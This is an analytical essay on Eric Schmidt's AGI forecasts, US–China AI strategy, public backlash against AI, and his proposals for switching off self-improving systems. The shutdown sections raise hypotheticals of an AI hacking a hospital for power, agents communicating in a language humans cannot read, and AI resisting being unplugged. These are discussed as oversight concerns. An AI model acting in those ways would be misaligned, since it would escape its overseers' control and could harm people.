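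Someone can think AGI is likely by 2030 and still call the date uncertain, so the first difference is smaller than it looks. The phrase "no clear path" is harder to reconcile with the Journal article, which had just described a possible path, although it did say "if". The difference over benefits matters most for policy, because there is less reason to hurry if current models can provide much of the benefit.

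Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suggested a less flattering explanation for the industry's new tone, telling Goldman that Altman was playing down the term AGI to avoid regulation while still building more powerful models. Tegmark's criticism was not aimed at Schmidt, and it fits him poorly because he kept discussing AGI in public. In December, Schmidt called the stakes of AGI "immense" and said it could shift the global balance of power.

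### Can the essay and the deterrence paper both be right?

The best argument that the essay and "Superintelligence Strategy" are compatible is that they deal with different parts of the same competition. The paper opposed a crash programme to reach AGI first, and one of its three parts was about using AI to strengthen the economy. If the threat of sabotage (MAIM) keeps both countries from winning a race to superintelligence, they can still compete over who makes better use of ordinary AI. Because the timing is uncertain, it also makes sense for a government to prepare for a dangerous race while putting most of its effort into uses of AI that are valuable whether or not that race is near.

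The best argument that the essay conflicts with MAIM concerns China. MAIM requires a Chinese government so alarmed by the prospect of American superintelligence that it would risk war to stop it. But Schmidt and Xu describe a country that is focused on using AI in areas such as hospitals and farming, and is not very interested in building AI that surpasses humans. China might still panic if an American lab came close, but a government that isn't paying much attention to superintelligence is a weak deterrent today.

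They also conflict over the value of a lead. In his talks that spring, Schmidt suggested that six months might be enough to make a lead in self-improving AI permanent, in which case it would hardly matter that China had better apps. If leads don't become permanent, wide use of AI matters a great deal, but the case for threatening data centres is much weaker.

Schmidt can hold both views consistently if he is unsure how fast AI will improve itself. His December article supports this reading, since he urged the United States both to strengthen its lead at the frontier and to speed up adoption. He wrote that the greatest risk was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". This fits the podcast's interpretation better than Farrell's. His emphasis had shifted since the Journal article, but he had not given up on AGI.

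### Is China's approach a choice?

The essay presents China's focus on applications as a strategy that America could learn from, and there is good evidence that this focus is deliberate. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Xu pointed out that the national AI+ plan never mentions AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment added that Beijing tells local officials to subsidise applications suited to their areas.

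But Sheehan also stressed that American export controls leave China short of advanced chips. With a limited supply, China cannot easily run AI in every factory and hospital and also train the largest models. Xu said much of the Chinese funding for training frontier models had dried up, and Sheehan said venture capital investment in China had fallen every year since 2021. Some people in China are still interested in AGI, including the founder of DeepSeek, who believes it may not be far off.

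Schmidt made a similar point a month after the essay. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) reported him saying that the chip restrictions had slowed China's AGI ambitions. If China has such ambitions, it focuses on applications partly because it lacks chips, so its example is weaker evidence that a country with plenty of chips should also focus on applications.

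In 2026 Schmidt estimated that China was about six months behind despite the export controls. Other evidence from that summer suggests a gap of months. In July, Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* put the Chinese model Kimi at about the level of Opus 4.8, or probably a little higher. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June. That comparison covers only released models, so the gap between the best systems inside the labs could be larger. Still, if China can stay this close while spreading AI through its economy, a country may be able to pursue both advanced models and wide use without giving up much of either.

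Schmidt also warned that Europe risks depending on American or Chinese models. He had argued in September 2025 that China's practice of publishing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, makes its models easier to adopt around the world. Events in 2026 made the warning more convincing. Hsu wrote in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that Chinese authorities had reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting overseas access to Chinese models. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide in June showed that Europeans could lose access to American models too.

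### More use, but little enthusiasm

A poll by the communications firm Edelman, which Schmidt cited in December 2025, supports the claim that China was ahead in everyday use of AI. Sixty percent of Chinese employees in the poll said they used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of American workers. China aims for 90% integration across key sectors by 2030. But weekly use is a crude measure because it doesn't show whether AI makes anyone more productive.

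American companies have since found that using more AI doesn't guarantee a return. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'You just hired a million bad employees'* that one executive estimated that spending on tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, rose from $20,000 in December 2025 to $1 million the following July. In October the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside tech, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). This finding makes Schmidt and Xu's claim that existing models can already deliver many of AGI's benefits look too optimistic, at least for ordinary businesses, though they could reply that companies still need to learn how to use the technology.

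Their prediction about public enthusiasm has proved less accurate. By August 2025, surveys cited by Wallace-Wells suggested that more than half of Americans had used AI tools and a third used them every day. Yet Metzl's *Why Graduates Are Booing Eric Schmidt (and the future of AI)* (May 2026) cited a poll in which 71% of Americans said AI development was moving too fast and 70% opposed data centres in their own communities. Sina's *凤凰网：AI成名校生求职拦路虎* (2026) reported that graduates at the University of Arizona booed Schmidt when he told them that AI would bring larger and faster changes than any earlier technology.

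Sheehan attributes the difference in optimism between the countries mostly to history. Since 1980, information technology has spread through China while incomes grew tenfold or even twentyfold. Americans associate the same technology with lost jobs, misinformation and harm to children from social media. If Sheehan is right, useful AI products will not by themselves make Americans as optimistic as the Chinese. Chinese optimism also has limits. Xu described serious anxiety among young people there about finding work.

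### Electricity, profits and marketing

In the 2025 essay, Schmidt blamed American hostility to AI on the fixation on AGI. In March 2026 he also blamed electricity bills. Schmidt (2026), in *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions*, noted that regulators had approved $11.6 billion in rate increases the year before and that at least six states were considering moratoriums on building data centres. Technology companies had just signed a White House pledge not to raise consumers' energy prices. Schmidt wanted them to go further and build data centres next to their own power sources, so that the centres would place "little to no burden" on the grid.

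That would address a real grievance, but the phrase overstates the case because Schmidt also wants these data centres to use the grid as a backup, and a utility has to keep enough capacity ready for that. He also has a commercial interest in the idea. The article identifies him as chairman of Bolt but doesn't mention that Bolt develops campuses combining data centres with power generation, starting with West Texas natural gas, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

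In July 2026 he and Xu published a second New York Times essay, about who benefits from AI. They called for a "populist AI agenda" in which government treats AI as a public project, much as NASA made space a national mission, according to Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026). They suggested sharing some AI profits with citizens, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, and subsidising tools that serve the public, such as those that help people navigate government services. They also wrote favourably about Chinese restraint, including court rulings that employers cannot dismiss workers just to replace them with AI. These positions differ sharply from Schmidt's 2023 recommendation to let companies set the boundaries. Chief Organizer welcomed the proposals but saw almost no chance that government or the companies would adopt them.

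By then the backlash was affecting policy. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new data centres. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had called his state "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025, promised tougher action on data centres after his election opponent attacked him over them.

After the November elections, Schmidt told Axios that the industry "does a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and talks only about the negatives. TechRadar's *'Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'* objected that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Gemini and can appreciate what they do but still be unhappy about AI. The objection is sound, and Schmidt's earlier work supports it, since better marketing would not lower electricity bills or share out profits.

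His public statements that autumn were hardly reassuring either. In October he said AI could eliminate thousands of jobs held by "glue people", employees who mainly coordinate others (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). He also said that companies and countries unable to adapt would end up on the sidelines of history (InternetUA, 2026, *Штучний інтелект змінить усе*).

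### Do frontier research and wide use compete?

Wide use of AI and the race to AGI compete for electricity and computing power. In his March article, Schmidt wrote that the industry expected about 16 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in 2026, but that only about 5 gigawatts of power generation was under construction. When capacity is this short, a company that uses more of it to train a new model has less left for serving customers.

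But wide use also pays for frontier research. In the October interview, Schmidt said Anthropic's revenue was growing twice as fast as Google's ever had, because customers were buying its tools to improve their work. That income helps pay for the next model, which may be able to do jobs the last one could not. The models that Schmidt and Xu wanted people to use in 2025 also existed only because companies had spent heavily on frontier research.

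Silicon Valley did not follow the essay's advice to stop obsessing over AGI. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), by August 2026 labs and investors were increasingly focusing on AI that improves itself, and one start-up with that aim had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers were also spending more on existing AI, so there is little sign that the race has crowded out use as the essay warned.

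The harder problem may be fitting AI into the way people and organisations work, which the economist Tyler Cowen calls the "human bottleneck". Schmidt proposes training workers and helping smaller businesses. Both proposals address that problem directly without requiring the labs to slow down.

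## Forecasts of AGI and self-improving AI, set against events

Schmidt has given many timelines for AGI and self-improving AI, ranging from one year to ten. Some are his own forecasts, while others describe what he calls the "San Francisco consensus", the belief common among AI developers that AI will transform the world within a few years. News reports often attribute both kinds to him.

Schmidt has misjudged AI before. While running Google, he doubted that machine learning would scale up or move beyond specialised tasks. He changed his mind after a 2012 experiment in which Google's neural network learned to recognise cats in YouTube images, and in February 2017 he told a security conference, "I was proven completely wrong" (Hackett, 2017, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*). That year he still thought general AI was decades away. In 2024 he told a Stanford audience that he revised his predictions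 every six months, according to the futurist blog The Digital Speaker.

### How the San Francisco consensus works

Schmidt set out the reasoning in a March 2026 talk at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He described a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers that builds an AI agent able to do their job. The company could run as many copies as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million, without paying or housing them. In his account, AI research has clear tests of whether a new model beats the last one, so the agents could tell which ideas work. Better models would make better agents, and progress would accelerate until it reached superintelligence. He said people in San Francisco expect this within two to three years.

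He thinks the developers believe this partly because they are watching AI overtake their skills. As a former programmer, he had the same experience, and said there was nothing he could do that AI could not. But programming suits AI unusually well because, as he pointed out, it has clear objectives, plenty of existing code to learn from and a small vocabulary compared with human language.

The step from a million agents to much faster progress is doubtful, because researchers also have to run experiments, which take time and computing power. If a share *s* of the work cannot go any faster and agents do the rest *k* times as fast, the research as a whole goes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would therefore only double the speed if experiments are half the work, or raise it tenfold if experiments are a tenth. The consensus could be roughly right or badly wrong,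 depending on how much of the work the agents cannot speed up.

Schmidt does not fully share the belief. In the same talk, he said recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet". He had spent the previous week reviewing work on it and found that scientists disagreed about the approach and that laboratory tests had succeeded only in limited cases.

### The forecasts

In a May 2024 interview with Noema magazine, *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, Schmidt said that AI agents would soon start working together and that a world of such agents was likely "within five years, not 10".

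His most quoted forecasts come from a talk in Washington on 10 April 2025. He said "we believe, as an industry" that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. He also put AGI three to five years away and superintelligence about six, as reported in Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. The partial transcript in *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* includes another one-year forecast, that AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics. Because he said "we" and called the vision the San Francisco consensus, these are best counted as the industry's forecasts, but he was not neutral about them, since he also called AI "underhyped".

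Schmidt distinguished his own forecast from those of AI developers most clearly at the RAISE Summit in July 2025. According to the organisers' summary, he said many developers expected the world to transform in about three years, while he expected it to take about six.

At Harvard that December he predicted that AI would learn on its own within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Teaching Itself?* gives the range as two to four years. Schmidt's words as quoted in the Crimson, "the belief is that this is coming", are less definite than its headline.

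The latest forecast comes from a podcast by Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The episode probably came out on Wednesday 21 October 2026, because the podcast releases full episodes on Wednesdays, according to its listing, and Fore reported on this one on 22 October. InternetUA reported a forecast of AGI in five to ten years but attributed it to "experts", so it may not be Schmidt's own.

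| When and where | Forecast | Whose view | Due | Score in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2017, security conference | General AI is decades away | Schmidt's | 2037 at the earliest | Not yet due |
| May 2024, Noema | A world of powerful, cooperating agents within five years | Schmidt's | May 2029 | Not yet due, partly here |
| April 2025, Washington | AI replaces most programmers within a year | Industry's | April 2026 | Missed |
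| April 2025, Washington | AI matches top graduate students in mathematics within a year | Industry's | April 2026 | Met by autumn 2026, perhaps late |
| April 2025, Washington | AGI in three to five years | Consensus | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| April 2025, Washington | Superintelligence in about six years | Consensus | 2031 | Not yet due |
| July 2025, RAISE Summit | The world transforms in about three years | Consensus | Mid-2028 | Not yet due |
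| July 2025, RAISE Summit | The same in about six years | Schmidt's | Mid-2031 | Not yet due |
| December 2025, Harvard | AI mathematicians within a year | "Many people" | December 2026 | Met |
| December 2025, Harvard | Self-improvement within four years | Unclear | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
| March 2026, Abundance Summit | Self-improvement leads to superintelligence in two to three years | Consensus | 2028 to 2029 | Not yet due |
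| October 2026, podcast | AGI in five to ten years | "Experts", perhaps also Schmidt's | 2031 to 2036 | Not yet due |

The forecasts since 2025 have shifted less in calendar years than the headlines suggest. The consensus date was mid-2028 in July 2025 and between 2028 and 2029 in March 2026. Schmidt's own six-year forecast ends in 2031, the first year of the range in the podcast. The forecasts concern different events, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that he became much more sceptical about timing after 2025.

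### Programming and mathematics

The forecast about programmers was largely right that AI would take over writing code, but wrong that it would replace the people. In April 2025 Schmidt said AI was writing around 10 to 20% of the code in research programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar labs. By late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Anthropic still had engineers in June 2026, when its *When AI builds itself* reported that each shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A month before the forecast's deadline, Schmidt himself said that top programmers would become more valuable, because people still had to control the systems.

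The mathematical forecasts did much better. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts described the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). No one expects a graduate student to produce such results, but they came after the April deadline, so they cannot show that AI reached the graduate standard on time.

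They also bear on Schmidt's claim in the October podcast, as reported by InternetUA, that AI could not yet produce fundamental knowledge beyond its training data. He thought, for example, that a model given all the mathematics known in 1902 could not discover general relativity. Taken broadly, the claim is wrong, because a proof that no one had found before was not in the training data. Schmidt had just noted that AI had solved ten very hard mathematical problems in a month.

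A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. The Riemann hypothesis and the Hirsch conjecture were questions that people had already asked, whereas Einstein also had to find a new way to think about gravity. Schmidt believes the real breakthrough will come when AI can apply a pattern from one field to another, for example by using the laws of fluid dynamics to design batteries. He described the same limit in his TED talk the year before, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, so his view of what is missing has stayed consistent even though his predicted dates have varied.

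### Is AI close to improving itself?

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In June 2026 it wrote, "We are not there yet". By then its agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The eightfold rise in code does not mean that research goes eight times faster. If coding were half the work and the rest went no faster, research would go about 1.8 times faster by the formula above.

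The length of tasks that AI can complete is growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, estimates the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027. The consensus would then look much more plausible, but a system that fails half the time still needs someone to catch its mistakes, and choices about what to research are harder to check than code.

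Even people who take rapid AI progress seriously do not all accept the San Francisco consensus. The futurist Ramez Naam made the case against a sudden takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In a November debate described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, several years later than any date in Schmidt's recent forecasts.

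### The definitions move too

Schmidt's April 2025 description of AGI was closer to a genius than to an ordinary capable person: "the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician". The definition he later co-authored with Hendrycks and colleagues requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. AI could meet the second definition years before the first. It could also excel at mathematics and still fail the second, for instance if it cannot store new long-term memories. A fair assessment of the April forecast has to use the April definition, even if the industry adopts an easier one by 2030.

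In April 2025, Schmidt defined superintelligence as computers "smarter than the sum of humans", as quoted by Fair Observer. The definition in "Superintelligence Strategy", published a month earlier, is easier to meet, because a system that far outperformed every individual would qualify even if it fell short of everyone working together.

The changes matter most for self-improvement. "The computers are now doing self-improvement", Schmidt said in April 2025, according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. He was describing AI that forms hypotheses, tests them in robotic laboratories and learns from the results. Eight months later at Harvard, he said self-improvement was "not true today". By March 2026 his test was whether a system could be told simply to start, learn everything and report what it had discovered. AI did not lose the ability between these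 statements, so his definition had changed. Self-improvement arrived before he forecast it under the looser definition, but had still not arrived a year later under the stricter one.

### When to pull the plug

Schmidt has said for years that people should be ready to switch such systems off. In an earlier Harvard talk, which the Effective Altruism Forum user Nikola transcribed in part, he imagined a computer that is told to learn everything, learns that it needs electricity, and hacks into a hospital to get more. If computers began talking to each other in a language people could not understand, he said, "We're going to unplug them all."

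Schmidt said in the talk that most people in the industry who had thought about self-improving AI expected "a very serious regulatory response", and that this made sense to him. Nikola read the talk as showing trust in AI labs to stop once self-improvement begins, but the transcribed words support a different reading. Schmidt came closer to trusting the labs in the 2024 Noema interview, where he said things would be fine as long as well-run Western companies faced shareholders and lawsuits, but he still wanted someone to verify what the companies did.

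In December 2024, Schmidt told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". He wanted someone ready to unplug the system and the AI to be unable to resist, according to *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024). In July 2025, he repeated the advice about agents' private languages, The Indian Sun (2025) reported.

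Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), which circulated in September 2026 and cited the Times of India, made Schmidt's advice to "turn it off" when people no longer understand an AI look new. It describes the same three trends as the Noema interview: longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), agents, and software written from plain instructions. It also repeats his forecast of thousand-step "recipes" for scientific problems within five years. The advice is almost certainly his 2024 remark again. Five years from the original interview is 2029, but a reader in September 2026 would have assumed 2031.

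The harder problem is knowing when to act, because a plan to unplug AI systems at a critical moment works badly if no such moment stands out. Schmidt told Noema in 2024 that capabilities would build up gradually and that there would be no single day when everyone realised what had happened. In December 2024 he told ABC that once computers could improve themselves, people should think seriously about unplugging them. Four months later he said that computers were already improving themselves, but he used the occasion to say AI was underhyped.

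In a December 2025 talk at Harvard, Schmidt said that somebody would have to say "We just went too far", but that people had not agreed where that point was. He wanted humans to stay in charge and called preserving human agency and freedom the highest duty. He did not propose a threshold for stopping, such as a level of autonomy in AI research.

### Who would do it?

The company running a system is best placed to switch it off, since it controls the computers and sees the warning signs first, but it also has the most to lose by doing so. Schmidt said in February 2025 that companies get such social and moral questions wrong because they are trying to maximise revenue, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). He has a similar conflict of interest. Fore reported that he owns roughly 1% of Anthropic, a stake that could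 be worth $20 billion if the company goes public at its target valuation.

An agreement among the companies would ease the fear of losing ground to a competitor. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs jointly cap their systems' intelligence and put safeguards in place before each increase in the cap. This resembles the industry agreement Schmidt wanted in May 2023, and it has the same weakness unless someone can check that labs comply and punish those that don't. Outsiders know little about how labs are trying to build self-improving AI. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) said a report on these efforts offered only a "rare look" inside.

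Schmidt gives government a larger role in overseeing AI than he did in 2023. By May 2024 he was praising governments for setting up institutes to test frontier models, and he expected them eventually to regulate the leading Western firms tightly. He wanted the United States and China to tell each other before they trained anything completely new. He imagined the most powerful computers being kept in army bases, behind barbed wire and machine guns. "Government has a role", he told ABC in December 2024, adding that technologists should not make these decisions alone.

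But part of the 2023 argument still holds. Schmidt told Noema that private companies would be the best verifiers in the West because they could hire the right people. He also said that AI would have to check AI because the task was too hard for humans alone. A private verifier can warn that a system is dangerous, but it would need a government to force an unwilling owner to turn the system off. Schmidt has not said which public body should have the power to order a shutdown or what evidence it would need.

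In March 2026 he seemed to doubt that such power could exist, saying that AI was not "stoppable or controllable by any government" or single company. The two positions are consistent only if unplugging means stopping one system. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, but that did not stop other developers. Schmidt expects there to be room for at least ten frontier companies worldwide, some of them in China. No one can unplug a model whose weights are already on computers around the world, which is one reason he worried about open models in 2024.

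Stopping development everywhere would therefore need an agreement between rivals. Schmidt expects one only after a disaster, perhaps a small biological or nuclear attack made possible by AI, brings American and Chinese leaders together. He stressed that he was describing what might happen, not endorsing it. He also did not want to slow AI down in the meantime. Dnevnik.ba reported that by September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had publicly called for slower development, with support from Altman and Elon Musk.

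In July 2026 Schmidt signed "We Must Act Now", an open letter organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that called for action before a crisis. *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026) reports more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. SantaBanta's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) also lists Schmidt as a signatory. The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could displace workers on a large scale. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it towards complementing people.

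The letter is worded loosely enough for people with very different forecasts to sign, so it gives little indication of when Schmidt expects AGI. It deals mainly with the economy, and its published demands do not include a pause or a way to shut down dangerous systems. Still, the economist Anton Korinek, who organised the letter, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". In 2023, by contrast, Schmidt had wanted government to hold back until it understood the technology better.
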